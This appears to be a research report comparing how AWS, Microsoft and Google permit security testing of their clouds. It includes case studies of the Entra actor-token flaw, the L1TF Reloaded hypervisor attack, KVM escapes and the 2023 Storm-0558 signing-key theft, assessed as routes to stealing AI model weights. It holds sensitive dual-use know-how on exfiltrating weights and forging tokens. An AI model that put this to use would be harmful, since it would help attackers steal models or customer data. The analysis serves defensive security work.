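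Microsoft's largest bounty award in the year to mid-2022 was $200,000, paid under the Hyper-V bounty (Microsoft, 2022). eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* gives the same figure for the largest award in the year to June 2026, when Microsoft paid 562 researchers more than $20 million in total. Nobody collected the full $250,000 in either year. Good Hyper-V exploits may be very rare, or the people who have them may be selling them elsewhere.

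### Microsoft's internal red team

Microsoft's own staff can continue testing past the point where outsiders have to stop. Microsoft describes full-time red teams that attack the live infrastructure of Azure and Microsoft 365 without warning the engineers and operators who run it. These teams try to breach the isolation between tenancies. Other staff have to detect the attack and respond as they would to a real one, and afterwards both groups share their findings.

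In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *The Art and Science of Microsoft’s Red Team* (2025), Nelson says that the team imitates attackers at every skill level, up to nation states. Nelson also describes an exercise from many years ago that the published rules would not allow an outside team to run. To get into a particular Microsoft building, the testers took over the security cameras, bought the same model of hand reader that the building used, and tampered with the entry system. When one of them scanned a hand at the door, the guard saw an error, assumed the equipment was faulty and let the tester in through a side door. Engineers worked out what had happened a few hours later, and Microsoft changed much of its physical security as a result.

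People therefore do test the layers beneath an Azure tenancy, and they do so realistically, but that does not establish whether they have rehearsed a theft of model weights. The red teams do not deliberately target customers' tenancies or data, so they presumably have to use Microsoft's own tenancies for the last step. Nelson told The BlueHat Podcast that the team must be careful what it shares because real attackers listen to such interviews for clues. That is a fair reason not to publish the results, but it means an AI developer does not know which attacks succeeded or how quickly Microsoft noticed them.

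### The actor token flaw

In July 2025 Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher outside Microsoft, found a way through the isolation that the company's red teams try to breach. *One Token to rule them all* describes the flaw, which was in Entra ID, the service that checks identities for Azure and Microsoft 365. Each organisation has its own Entra tenancy, with its own users and administrators. Mollema found that a credential from one tenancy could give access to almost any other in the world. The exceptions were probably those in government clouds that run separately.

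The attack relied on two weaknesses. The first was in undocumented credentials called actor tokens, which Microsoft's services used to act on a user's behalf when communicating with one another. These tokens lasted 24 hours, nobody could revoke them, and they bypassed the access restrictions that customers set. The second was in an old interface for managing Entra, which did not check that a token came from the same tenant as the user it was impersonating.

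Mollema found the combination while preparing conference talks, by changing a request from one test tenancy so that it named another. Mollema expected Entra to refuse it, but the error was that the user did not exist, which suggested that Entra had accepted the token. With the identifier of a real user in the second tenancy, the request returned that tenancy's data. Mollema repeated the test in a few more test tenancies and reported the flaw the same day.

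An attacker could have used the flaw to impersonate a customer's most senior administrator. Such administrators can give themselves rights over everything the organisation keeps in Azure, which for an AI developer could include stored weights and the keys to them. Such changes would usually have left a record, but the record would have looked much as if a legitimate administrator had made them. Reading the directory of users, groups and settings would have left no trace in the customer's logs.

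Mollema's discovery shows what Microsoft's rules allow an outsider to find. The flaw led directly from one tenant to another, so Mollema could prove it without exploring anything in between. Mollema did not test whether it was possible to reach a specific company's files, or whether Microsoft would have noticed. Microsoft asked Mollema to stop testing the day after the report. Read literally, the April 2025 ban on testing Microsoft's assets would have prohibited the experiment if it was still in force, although the same rules encouraged testers to use trial tenants to prove cross-tenant access. Microsoft treated the report as legitimate.

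Microsoft released a fix worldwide within three days of the report, and in August it stopped customers' applications from obtaining actor tokens for the old interface. It published a notice on 4 September, which The Stack called "bare-bones". The official MITRE (2025) record lists the flaw as CVE-2025-55241, with a severity of 10 out of 10. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft told customers in the notice that they did not need to do anything. Customers learned how serious the flaw had been when Mollema published the details on 17 September. Microsoft found no sign in its internal records that anyone had abused the flaw. Customers could search their own logs for suspicious changes, but they could not check whether someone had read their directory.

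## Google Cloud: what may be tested, and how the three providers compare

Google's rules for customers are the shortest of the three providers'. The *Cloud Security FAQ* says customers can run penetration tests on their own cloud infrastructure without contacting Google. They must follow the acceptable use policy and the terms of service, make sure a test affects only their own projects (the units into which a customer divides its tenancy), and report any vulnerability through Google's reward programme. Unlike AWS, Google does not set a list of permitted services in the FAQ. It also asks for no extra form for red-team exercises.

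An AI developer can therefore have a team steal its weights from its own storage without Google knowing in advance. Google's monitoring may still detect the theft. In what Google calls extremely rare cases, its software mistakes a customer's deliberate activity for an intruder's. The customer can then appeal with a business justification, and Google promises an answer within two business days.

Google's restrictions are in its acceptable use policy, which currently bars customers from using its services "to test or reverse-engineer the Services in order to find limitations or vulnerabilities", unless their agreement expressly permits it. The same ban was in the policy of 13 October (Google, 2025) and the version of 9 February (Google, 2026), which the current text has replaced. The ban covers the hypervisor, the storage service and the service that checks identities. It doesn't affect an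 ordinary test of the tenancy, because a customer's own software running on a rented machine is not one of Google's services. Google can suspend or terminate service to a customer who breaks the policy.

A large customer can negotiate over the exception. A developer that has promised Google more than $100 billion, as Anthropic has, could ask for a clause that lets its red team test named systems. A small developer will presumably get the standard terms.

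Google also bans phishing and the distribution of Trojan horses through its services, with no stated exception for a client that has agreed to be the target. As on Azure, a cautious team would send its forged emails from outside the provider's services. Red-team exercises also routinely involve planting a remote-control program, and the team would want written confirmation before doing this on the developer's rented machines.

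### Customers who are also researchers

Google pays outsiders to report the kind of flaw that it tells customers not to look for. *Introducing Google Cloud's new Vulnerability Reward Program* (Cote and Tulasiram, 2024) announced a separate bounty program for Google's cloud business in October 2024. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*, more than $3.5 million of the 2025 total went to people who reported cloud flaws.

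In early 2025, Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covered, in principle, any Google Cloud product that handled reasonably sensitive user data. Google offered between $50,000 and $101,010 for a breach of the production environment behind most of its cloud products. Read access is enough to steal model weights, but a flaw that bypassed access controls and let an attacker read another customer's data without changing it earned at most $25,000, or 50% more for an exceptional report.

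Researchers may attack only their own accounts. Google asks them not to phish its employees, sneak into its offices or attempt denial of service, and to report a potential flaw as soon as they find it. They don't need to explore further to show how serious the flaw is, because Google's panel works out the maximum impact itself and bases the payment on it.

Someone who probes Google's public websites without an account has not agreed to a customer contract and can follow the reward rules alone. But a researcher who attacks the hypervisor from a rented virtual machine is also a customer and has accepted the acceptable use policy. AWS has a clause stating which of its texts takes precedence, but Google's reward rules have none, and its acceptable use policy recognises only permission given in "the Agreement", meaning the customer's contract. The early 2025 reward rules also lack the promise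 not to sue that AWS and Microsoft make, and they state that testing must not violate any law.

Google probably treats the reward programme as permission for anyone who follows its rules, since otherwise it would be paying people for breaching their contracts. A developer that hires a team to attack Google's services is relying on this interpretation. If Google disagrees, the developer has more to lose than a lone researcher, because Google could suspend the account through which the developer serves its users.

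Google's treatment of one researcher supports the generous reading. *StubZero*, by the pseudonymous bug hunter brutecat, describes two routes into Google Cloud's production environment, the first found with another researcher. Google paid $60,000 for the first in January 2026 and $75,000 for the second in April, then $13,337 for a related flaw that was still open in May. Before taking the second attack further, brutecat asked Google's security team for approval. The team confirmed the flaw was exploitable and told brutecat to stop.

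Google's staff then continued the investigation. Brutecat had the impression that they found significantly more impact than the original report showed, although Google was vague about its reasons for the size of the award. If so, the staff traced how far an intruder could have gone, but neither brutecat nor Google's customers learned what they found.

### The award for taking over any project

In late October 2026 Google added a larger award, Root-in-Cloud. It pays $250,000 for research that demonstrates full administrative control, according to *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (Arghire, 2026). A Russian security-news report, *Взломайте Google без чужих паролей — получите $250 000* (Antipov, 2026), lists the conditions. The attack must work against any project or organisation, without special configuration on the victim's side. It must give the attacker an owner's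 powers or complete control of the system that manages access. Attacks that rely on stolen or leaked credentials, earlier access or deception don't count.

To prove success, the researcher breaks into a service account that Google has set aside as a target and supplies cryptographic evidence. This is more realistic than testing between two trial tenancies, which Microsoft encourages, because the researcher doesn't control the target's settings. It also tests something close to what an AI developer would want to know, since an attacker who can take over any project can take over the one that holds the weights.

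The test stops being realistic if the attack goes through Borg, the system that runs Google's production services. A researcher who runs code there must stop immediately, and Google disqualifies anyone who gains further privileges, extracts working credentials or moves to other machines. A panel then judges whether the attack could have led to the takeover of an arbitrary project. The researcher may get the full $250,000 based on that judgement, without anyone outside Google seeing the remaining steps tried.

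The programme also depends on how fast reviewers can work. Antipov reports that total submissions have risen sharply over the past 18 months while the number of valid ones has stayed level, and that reviewers increasingly have to filter out mistaken conclusions by AI. The cloud programme remains open, but Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google has stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in a separate programme for open-source software, after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers.

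### kvmCTF

Google has a separate contest for the hypervisor. Its cloud builds on KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux operating system. Because KVM is open source, anyone can study the code and attack a copy at home. When Google (2024) launched kvmCTF, it offered money for doing so on a machine that Google supplies. (CTF stands for "capture the flag", a type of hacking contest in which a secret string, the flag, proves that an attack worked.)

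The contest machine is a physical host that runs a single virtual machine, called the guest. Participants reserve a time slot, log in to the guest and try to attack the host from there. Google accepts only previously unknown flaws and pays according to what the attack achieves.

| Result of the attack | Reward |
|---|---|
| Full escape from the virtual machine | $250,000 |
| Writing to any chosen place in memory | $100,000 |
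| Reading any chosen place in memory | $50,000 |
| Writing only at a position relative to some other data | $50,000 |
| Denial of service | $20,000 |
| Reading only at a position relative to some other data | $10,000 |

For the lesser results, participants can choose a host that runs KASAN, a debugging tool that detects illegal uses of memory. Triggering KASAN is enough to earn a flag, so they don't need to build a complete exploit. Google pays $50,000 for reading any chosen memory, twice Microsoft's maximum for a Hyper-V flaw that only leaks information.

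The contest has produced at least one full escape. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim used Januscape, a flaw that lets code in a guest corrupt the host operating system's memory. According to Paganini's *Januscape* (2026), the flaw had been in Linux since August 2010, and Kim's exploit is the first publicly documented KVM escape that works on both Intel and AMD processors. Google paid the full $250,000, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). Linux developers have since fixed the flaw.

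### From the contest machine to the fleet

Januscape proves that KVM contained an exploitable escape for almost 16 years, while anyone could read the code. A state agency might have found it at any point and kept it secret. Because the contest machine had no customers to harm, Kim could also take the attack as far as controlling the host, which no provider's rules allow on live systems.

It is much less clear what Kim's escape would have achieved in Google's data centres. In the disclosure that Openwall (2026) published in July, Kim wrote that the flaw threatens hosts that accept untrusted guests and expose nested virtualisation, which lets customers run virtual machines inside their virtual machines. The disclosure names Google's cloud and AWS as examples of services at risk. But a production host may run a different version of the code, with other defences, and may not offer nested virtualisation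 to every customer. Kim won the award on a machine that Google had set up for the purpose, so the award doesn't show what the escape would do on a production host.

The contest also ends with the escape from a virtual machine, and a theft of weights would become difficult after that point. If an AI developer rents whole machines, an attacker who escapes from another customer's virtual machine lands on a different host and still has to find a route to the developer's storage. The contest machine, like a laboratory copy of Hyper-V, isn't connected to a production network, so contestants can't use it to test whether such a route exists.

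Researchers can answer some of these questions by testing the live cloud with Google's permission. The Amsterdam researchers did this with an attack that earned them $151,515, the cloud programme's maximum reward at the time.

### When the developer owns the data centre

Because Google runs the data centres behind Gemini, its red team can try to steal the model's weights through the hypervisor, the control plane, Google's employees or the guards at its buildings. Google would still have to protect the cloud customers who share some of those systems and get permission from suppliers or landlords to test anything they own. These limits are minor compared with those on a tenant.

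Google says in its FAQ that it designs its own servers, runs its own operating system on them and controls the entire hardware stack, which it says lets it respond quickly to weaknesses. It also mentions more than 500 security engineers, but that number is probably out of date because the same page still refers to G Suite, a name Google dropped in 2020. Google's control of the hardware allows it to test the hardware, but doesn't establish that anyone has tried to steal Gemini's weights through the firmware or a bribed technician, and outsiders can't check.

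Under its reward rules, Google issues a public identifier for every critical cloud vulnerability, whether or not the person who reported it wants one. The public can therefore see some of the flaws that outsiders find, but not what Google's own testers attempted. Some of these flaws are probably relevant to Gemini too, because Google says that cloud customers' projects benefit from the same security model as its other products.

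Google also runs a bounty for its AI products, which pays at most $5,000 for model theft, according to Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*. That seems very low for Gemini's weights, but Google passes reports to whichever of its programmes pays most, so someone who reached the weights by breaking into the production environment could presumably claim a cloud award instead.

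Google has a strong reason to test the infrastructure it owns, since it would bear the loss if someone stole Gemini, but it has no particular reason to publish the results. A developer that rents infrastructure can demand evidence from its host, but no customer is in that position with Gemini or with the models that Meta and SpaceX run in their own data centres. If Google fixes a flaw in a shared layer to protect Gemini, any weights that Anthropic keeps on Google's cloud also become safer, but Anthropic may never hear that the flaw existed.

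### The three sets of rules side by side

The providers differ most in how they treat a team that stays inside the developer's tenancy. Microsoft and Google don't ask for notice of a red-team exercise, while AWS asks for a form describing the plan. Their public rules are similar for the infrastructure beneath the tenancy. All three leave room for a researcher to show that a flaw exists in the hypervisor or the control plane, but don't allow the researcher to explore what further access it gives. Microsoft and Google pay for reports of such flaws, while AWS doesn't publicly offer payment.

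In the table, "special permission" means that the provider's published terms have at some point mentioned agreeing to such a test beforehand. "Forbidden" means that the public rules don't allow the test, though any provider could privately waive its own ban. "As research" means that the provider bars customers from running the attack as their own test but appears to accept it under its disclosure or reward programme.

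| Move | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the developer's own machines | Allowed on listed services; special permission for red-team exercises | Allowed | Allowed |
| Use the developer's cloud accounts to reach stored weights | Allowed; special permission for red-team exercises | Allowed | Allowed |
| Break out of a virtual machine into the hypervisor | Allowed up to first proof, as research | Allowed up to first proof, by implication | Allowed up to first proof, as research; full escape allowed on the kvmCTF machine |
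| Attack the control plane | Allowed up to first proof, as research | Allowed up to first proof, between the team's own tenancies | Allowed up to first proof, as research |
| Deceive the provider's staff | Allowed by special permission | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Enter a data centre | Allowed by special permission | Forbidden | Forbidden |

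## The Amsterdam study: an authorised attack on Google's and Amazon's hypervisors

By May 2025, seven academics, six of them at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, had attacked live Google and AWS servers with both companies' permission. On Google Cloud, they read a secret key out of another virtual machine. This went well past the point where the providers' public rules require outsiders to stop, which is the first proof of a vulnerability. Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues describe the attack in *Rain*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, and call it L1TF Reloaded after one of the two old flaws it combines.

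### How the researchers got permission

VUSec, the university's systems-security group, invited Google to Amsterdam to discuss research ideas and some time later proposed this project, according to Google's account, quoted in Paganini (2025), *$150K awarded for L1TF Reloaded exploit that bypasses cloud mitigations*. Google paid for a dedicated host, a physical machine reserved for one customer. AWS also sponsored part of the work, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers determine old vulnerabilities pose real-world threat to sensitive data*.

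The researchers told both companies in advance which machines they would attack and when. Otherwise they rented virtual machines through regular accounts, like ordinary customers. Neither company told them which version of the host software it ran or which defences it had switched on. The researchers worked out much of this by leaking fragments of the host's records and comparing them with the same records on their own server, where they could see everything.

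The researchers ran every attack on dedicated hosts, so the only virtual machines within reach were their own. They first got confirmation that dedicated hosts run in the same environment and configuration as shared ones, according to *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* (Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues, 2025), which they sent to the companies on 7 May. Without that confirmation, anyone could have dismissed the results as a quirk of dedicated hosts. The researchers had to take the companies' word for it, but neither company had a motive to exaggerate how far a weakness in its own cloud extended.

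### Two flaws that seemed harmless apart

To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it fetched may stay briefly in the L1 cache, a small, very fast memory inside each processor core. Attacks that recover this data have been known since 2018, when researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown. They have posed little threat to ordinary computer users, because an attacker who can already run code on someone's laptop has easier ways to steal data. Cloud providers are more exposed because they sell "remote code execution as a service", in the words of the talk description for WHY2025's *Spectre in the real world* (2025).

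The first of the two flaws, L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), affects older Intel processors. A virtual machine can prepare a deliberately invalid request for any address in the host's memory. If the data at that address is in the L1 cache, the processor briefly works with it before rejecting the request, and the virtual machine can infer the data from small differences in timing.

A complete software fix would mean turning off a hardware feature that virtual machines rely on for speed. Google and AWS chose an approach that slowed machines less, and tried to ensure that the cache held nothing worth reading. Their hypervisors cleared it at many of the points where a virtual machine was about to run, and never let two customers' machines use the same core at once. This left a gap because each core runs two streams of instructions, called threads, side by side. The hypervisor could still be working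 on one thread while a virtual machine ran on the other. According to Linux's documentation, it was debatable whether anyone could exploit this, since the hypervisor normally handles little data of interest at those moments.

The second flaw can make the hypervisor load data that an attacker wants into the cache. Programs constantly check that a requested item is on a list before reading it. The processor may guess that the check will succeed and fetch whatever is at the requested position, even if that is far beyond the end of the list. In a full Spectre attack, another line of code then leaks the fetched data, and programmers look for such lines and remove them. Without that line, the data stays in the cache. Security researchers call this pattern half-Spectre, and it is still very common because it seemed harmless.

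L1TF Reloaded uses both of the attacker's threads. One sends the hypervisor a routine request containing an index far out of range, which makes the hypervisor load data the attacker has chosen into the cache. The other uses L1TF to read that data. The providers' rule about sharing cores helped the attack by guaranteeing that the attacker's two threads would run on the same core.

That gave the researchers a way to read any address, but a cloud server has hundreds of gigabytes of memory and they didn't know where the key was. They found it by following the host's records from their virtual machine to the list of others, then to the victim's memory map, and finally to the program that held the key. Single readings were often wrong, so after every few steps they checked that they had arrived where they expected. They could also check the key, because it is built from two large prime numbers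 and a misread number would almost certainly not be prime.

### Results on Google Cloud and AWS

The researchers targeted the private key of a web server in a second virtual machine. Anyone who holds that key can impersonate the website. On Google Cloud, they ran the full attack 28 times across six hosts and recovered the whole key correctly in 25 runs. Successful runs took 14.2 hours on average. Finding the starting point in the host's memory took 10.9 of those hours, though it could take from half an hour to three days. The three unsuccessful runs failed at this step.

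Those hosts were mostly idle, unlike a shared cloud server. The researchers therefore filled a host with virtual machines that copied huge files, downloaded data and churned the cache, while an outside server contacted the victim's website 100 times a second. The attack worked in all ten runs and took 15.2 hours on average.

| | Google Cloud (N1 machines) | AWS (C5 machines) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading speed used | About one byte a second | About one byte a second |
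| Bytes read correctly at that speed | About 50% | About 95% |
| Data from the host | Leaked | Leaked, but nothing sensitive |
| Data from the other virtual machine | Leaked, including the private key | None |

AWS did better even though the researchers could read its host's memory more accurately. They detected two victim machines but could not read their contents. The AWS hypervisor does not keep customers' memory in its own address map, so an attacker who makes it fetch data has no address to give it for another customer's secrets. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a policy of designing against whole classes of weakness, including those that nobody yet knows how to exploit, and the policy worked in this case. This result is better evidence for the Nitro design than NCC Group's review, because these researchers were trying to break it.

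The researchers limited their claims about AWS to what they had tested. They did not check whether other customers' data might remain in less obvious places, such as the buffers that hold data on its way to a disk or network. They had found some of a victim machine's administrative records, which at first seemed out of reach, in another part of the host's memory. An attacker who can read even non-sensitive host data also learns where things are in memory, which makes a second flaw easier to exploit. In August 2018, AWS's *L1 Terminal Fault Speculative Execution Issue* (2018) told customers that all its EC2 hosts had new protections against L1TF. Seven years later, the researchers' attack could still read the host's own data, but not customers' data.

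### Months without an alarm

Neither company's monitoring caught the attack, although Google had been running systems since 2018 meant to detect certain kinds of L1TF attack. According to the May report, versions of the attack ran on both clouds "for weeks on end". The whole effort, including development, took several months, according to the later paper.

The evidence for this comes from the companies themselves, which had no reason to invent a failure. The failure doesn't mean that they would miss every intruder. This type of attack causes no errors and changes no files, and Hertogh and colleagues know of no reliable way for a hypervisor to detect it. Someone who broke into the host and began copying files from other machines would leave more traces. The attack also couldn't have surprised the companies' security staff, because some of their colleagues knew the schedule.

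### The fixes and the companies' responses

The researchers wrote a Linux patch that fixes the piece of half-Spectre code they had used, and both companies installed it. They consider this kind of fix weak, because nobody has a reliable way to find all such code and programmers keep adding more. Google had tried to remove it from KVM in 2020, but the researchers still found their example by reading the code by hand. Google also made a more lasting repair. On its vulnerable processors, the hypervisor now normally runs with a restricted view of memory that leaves out sensitive data, much as AWS's already did. But the hypervisor has to be able to read its own data, so some host memory will remain exposed to attacks like this.

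The researchers made the attack public on 11 August 2025 at WHY2025, a Dutch hacker conference, about three months after they reported it. Google paid them $151,515, the first award at the top tier of its cloud reward programme. The amount was probably the standard maximum of $101,010 plus the 50% bonus for an exceptional report.

On the day of the talk, Google told customers in one of Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* that it had worked with academic researchers and fixed the problem across its servers, and that customers did not need to do anything. In the bulletin, Google warned that an attacker could "potentially read sensitive data" from the processor's cache, but did not mention that the researchers had already taken a key from another virtual machine on a production server. The researchers disclosed this in the paper, which they released anonymously the same day, and in a blog post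 they published jointly with Google in September.

AWS called the research "impressive", CyberScoop reports. In *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, Saidi assured customers that the data in their virtual machines was not at risk, which matches the researchers' findings. AWS stressed that Nitro's architecture, not just patches, protected the data, according to Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025).

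### What one byte a second means for model weights

At one byte a second, copying a terabyte would take nearly 32,000 years, and copying the two-terabyte weights of a trillion-parameter model would take twice that. Stealing one terabyte within a month would require almost 400,000 copies of the attack running in parallel, each reading a different part. The attack also doesn't reach the accelerators' memory, which holds most of a running model's weights.

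An attacker could read an encryption key much faster than the weights themselves, because the key that encrypts a weights file is typically only 32 bytes long. Once the attacker has located the key, reading it would take about half a minute in principle, though misread bytes make it slower in practice. The researchers took 0.4 hours to recover 256 bytes in the last stage of the attack. At that pace, reading a 32-byte key would take about three minutes, after most of a day spent finding it.

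A serving machine's login credential would be a better target than a file key, because the key is useless without the encrypted file and the credential gives access to both the key and the file. With the credential, the attacker could download the weights within hours instead of using the slow leak, and the cloud's logs would record the download as a legitimate request.

Developers can reduce this danger without anyone's permission by making credentials expire quickly and configuring the storage and key services to reject requests from outside their own network. The network restriction is harder to get around than the short expiry. An attacker might get around the expiry by reading each new credential as it appears, because the long search for the starting point presumably doesn't have to be repeated.

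### Older chips and shared machines

L1TF affects Intel processors up to the Coffee Lake generation, and Intel fixed the flaw in the hardware of later ones. Hertogh and colleagues estimated from published specifications that 4 of AWS's 10 Intel-based general-purpose machine types and 4 of Google's 20 might run on affected chips. They could not find out how many machines of each type the companies have.

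The machines that run large models mostly have newer processors. Another Google bulletin from August 2025 lists the processors in its A3 and A4 machines, which carry Nvidia GPUs, and in its v5p machines, which carry Google's own TPUs. All have Intel's Sapphire Rapids or Emerald Rapids processors, which came out years after Coffee Lake, so L1TF Reloaded would not work on them.

The attacker's virtual machine also has to run on the same physical machine as the victim's. The researchers arranged this by putting both on one dedicated host. In a shared cloud, the provider decides where each virtual machine runs. An attacker could rent many of them and check which other customers were on the same hardware, but might wait a long time to share a machine with a particular company. A developer that rents whole accelerator servers doesn't share them with other customers.

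However, an AI developer runs many ordinary machines besides its accelerator servers. They manage logins, install software and schedule training jobs, and some hold powerful credentials. If one of them ran on an old shared host at Google in early 2025, a stranger could have read its secrets. The developer could have avoided this by paying for newer or dedicated hosts, but it could not have learned from Google's public statements before August 2025 that it needed to.

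### Two faster leaks in 2026

Other hypervisor flaws can leak memory much faster than the Amsterdam attack's one byte a second. In November 2026, researchers from the firm Terra Security read about 127 gigabytes of a server's memory from inside a virtual machine they had rented at DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud provider, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). A bug in KVM let them supply a forged table of memory addresses, which the processor followed as if it were real. This let them read the memory directly instead of inferring it from the cache.

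The flaw affects only AMD hosts with nested virtualisation, the feature that Januscape also relied on, and many of the providers the researchers surveyed had not enabled it on their AMD hosts. A 2022 security patch introduced the bug. The researchers reported it through DigitalOcean's bug bounty, and the company confirmed that the attack could read memory on its live hosts. The researchers tested writing to memory only on their own server, where they altered the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a takeover has not been demonstrated on DigitalOcean's hosts.

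A month earlier, Paulos Yibelo of the firm pwn.ai had shown a leak in the live service of Vercel, which hosts web applications. Vercel had invited hackers to attack the compartments in which it runs customers' code. Each specially made network packet that Yibelo sent could return about 32 bytes of the host's memory, and the packets could continue indefinitely, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). At 10,000 packets a second, a rate chosen only for illustration, reading a terabyte would take about five weeks. Yibelo used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of the reasoning. The same flaw gave administrator control of a host, but Yibelo showed this only on machines set up to match Vercel's. Vercel said that no one in the challenge had read a customer's files or secrets.

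Vercel rents whole physical machines from Amazon and divides them into small virtual machines. The flaw was in the Linux kernel that runs on the host. Presumably that kernel counts as Vercel's own software under its contract with Amazon, which would explain why Vercel could invite people to attack it. An AI developer that rents whole servers and runs its own host software could also invite attacks on that software. The Nitro hardware and firmware underneath would still belong to Amazon.

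### The need for the provider's consent

The Amsterdam study shows that outsiders can test a cloud provider's hypervisor. The researchers attacked the live software on two of the three largest clouds, completed a theft on one of them, and published their success rates and code. Google and AWS both used the code to reproduce the attack. Customers still can't run a test like this without permission, because both companies' standard terms forbid it.

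The study is also strong evidence that a provider's own testing is not enough. Google had known about L1TF for seven years, had searched for the kind of code that the researchers exploited, and had built monitoring for such attacks. Yet a university group, rather than Google, showed that someone could still steal a customer's key.

Yet the group could do this only because the companies agreed. Google and AWS could have refused free access or declined to confirm that dedicated hosts are the same as shared ones. Even so, Google confirmed that a secret defence was garbling half of the bytes but would not explain it, and AWS did not specify exactly which memory it hides from the hypervisor. The researchers urged Amazon to publish those details, since its customers' security depends on them.

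Hertogh and colleagues argue that providers with closed policies put users at more risk than Google and Amazon did, and they don't conclude that either company's security was poor. Their argument is plausible, but both companies gave them free access and one paid them a large sum, so they are not fully independent judges. A hostile state would have needed only an ordinary account to carry out the attack, not the companies' cooperation.

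An AI developer with a large enough contract could propose a similar study to its cloud provider. But the Amsterdam study was safe because a dedicated host has no other customers on it, and that isolation covers only the hypervisor and the hardware below it. The control plane serves every customer, so to let outsiders attack it as thoroughly as the Amsterdam group attacked the hypervisor, a provider would have to build them a separate copy or trust them with the live one.

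## The 2023 theft of a Microsoft signing key by state hackers

In May and June 2023, hackers affiliated with the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department, using a cryptographic key that belonged to Microsoft's identity service. That service is part of the control plane, which customers may probe only until they have proved that a flaw exists. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts that investigated major cyber incidents, concluded that the intrusion should never have happened.

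Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558. Investigators link it to the 2009 attacks on Google and more than two dozen other companies, and to the 2011 theft of secret keys from RSA, which makes devices that generate login codes. Cloud providers therefore had more than a decade's warning that such groups attack login systems.

### What the key could do

When someone signs in to a cloud service, the identity service checks their password and issues a token, a short digital document that identifies the user. It signs the token with a private key. The mail service checks the signature against a matching public key and opens the user's mailbox without ever handling the password. Anyone who steals the private key can write tokens for other people without knowing their passwords.

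Microsoft kept separate keys for consumer accounts and for business and government accounts. The stolen key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it also worked for business accounts. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing the public keys for both kinds of account in a shared list. Its software library could check that a signature was valid, but not that the key was the right kind for the account. When the mail system switched to the shared list in 2022, its developers wrongly assumed that the library checked both. Business mail then accepted tokens signed with a consumer key, so Storm-0558 could open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

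The hackers used this power sparingly. Besides the 22 organisations, the Board counted 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, R. Nicholas Burns. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

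### How a customer noticed

The State Department found the intrusion because it paid for a premium licence that included a log of every access to its mailboxes. Its analysts had written a rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that raised an alert when an application opened mailboxes in an unusual way. The rule triggered on 16 June 2023. It had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

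Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or compromised devices, and it took ten days to discover that they were forging tokens. The Commerce Department, another victim, learned of the intrusion from Microsoft. It could not examine the earlier activity itself because it had no premium licence, and Microsoft had collected the detailed logs only for customers who paid for them.

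### How the hackers got the key

Microsoft does not know how or when Storm-0558 stole the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who copied the key during its creation and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023 it published the explanation it considered most probable. In this account, a signing system crashed in April 2021 and left the key in a snapshot of its memory, staff moved the snapshot to the corporate network, and the hackers reached it there through an engineer's account. *Storm-0558 Update*, from the cloud security company Wiz, says this explanation "raises as many questions as it answers".

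Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a snapshot containing the key. It told the Board in November 2023 but did not correct its public explanation until March 2024. Its leading hypothesis is still that the key leaked from the signing environment by mistake and that the hackers took it through the engineer's account.

The group certainly got into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. Microsoft believes that the hackers had compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks before Microsoft bought the company in 2020, and that Microsoft then gave the device access to its own network. Once inside, the hackers looked for documents about identity systems. No direct evidence connects this intrusion to the stolen key, and nobody has established whether the group took other keys.

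### What kind of check would have found each failure

A customer's penetration test could not have found most of the failures the Board identifies. The verdicts in this table are inferences from the Board's account and Microsoft's current testing rules.

| Failure | Customer's test | Test of the provider | Audit of key handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys in 2021 | No | Only by chance | Yes |
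| No alert warned staff about old keys | No | Only by chance | Yes |
| One key signed tokens for all consumers | No | Yes, if the team obtained the key | Yes |
| Business mail accepted a consumer key | A hint at most | Yes, if the team had a key | Only if auditors also examined the mail system |
| Microsoft could not detect forged tokens | No | Yes | Yes, if auditors asked how it would |
| Microsoft did not protect the key well enough | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
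| Microsoft lacked the logs to trace the theft | No | Yes, if staff had to reconstruct the attack | Yes |
| Microsoft let a compromised device onto its network | No | Yes, if the team started from such a device | No |

An audit would have been the quickest way to find the old key. Microsoft had been replacing its consumer keys by hand, but stopped after the process contributed to a major outage in 2021. It had meant to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. Anyone who asked for a dated list of active keys in 2022 would have seen the problem within minutes. Customers might even have noticed it themselves, because identity services publish the public halves of their active keys. A customer that saved the list every year could in principle have seen that one key was never removed.

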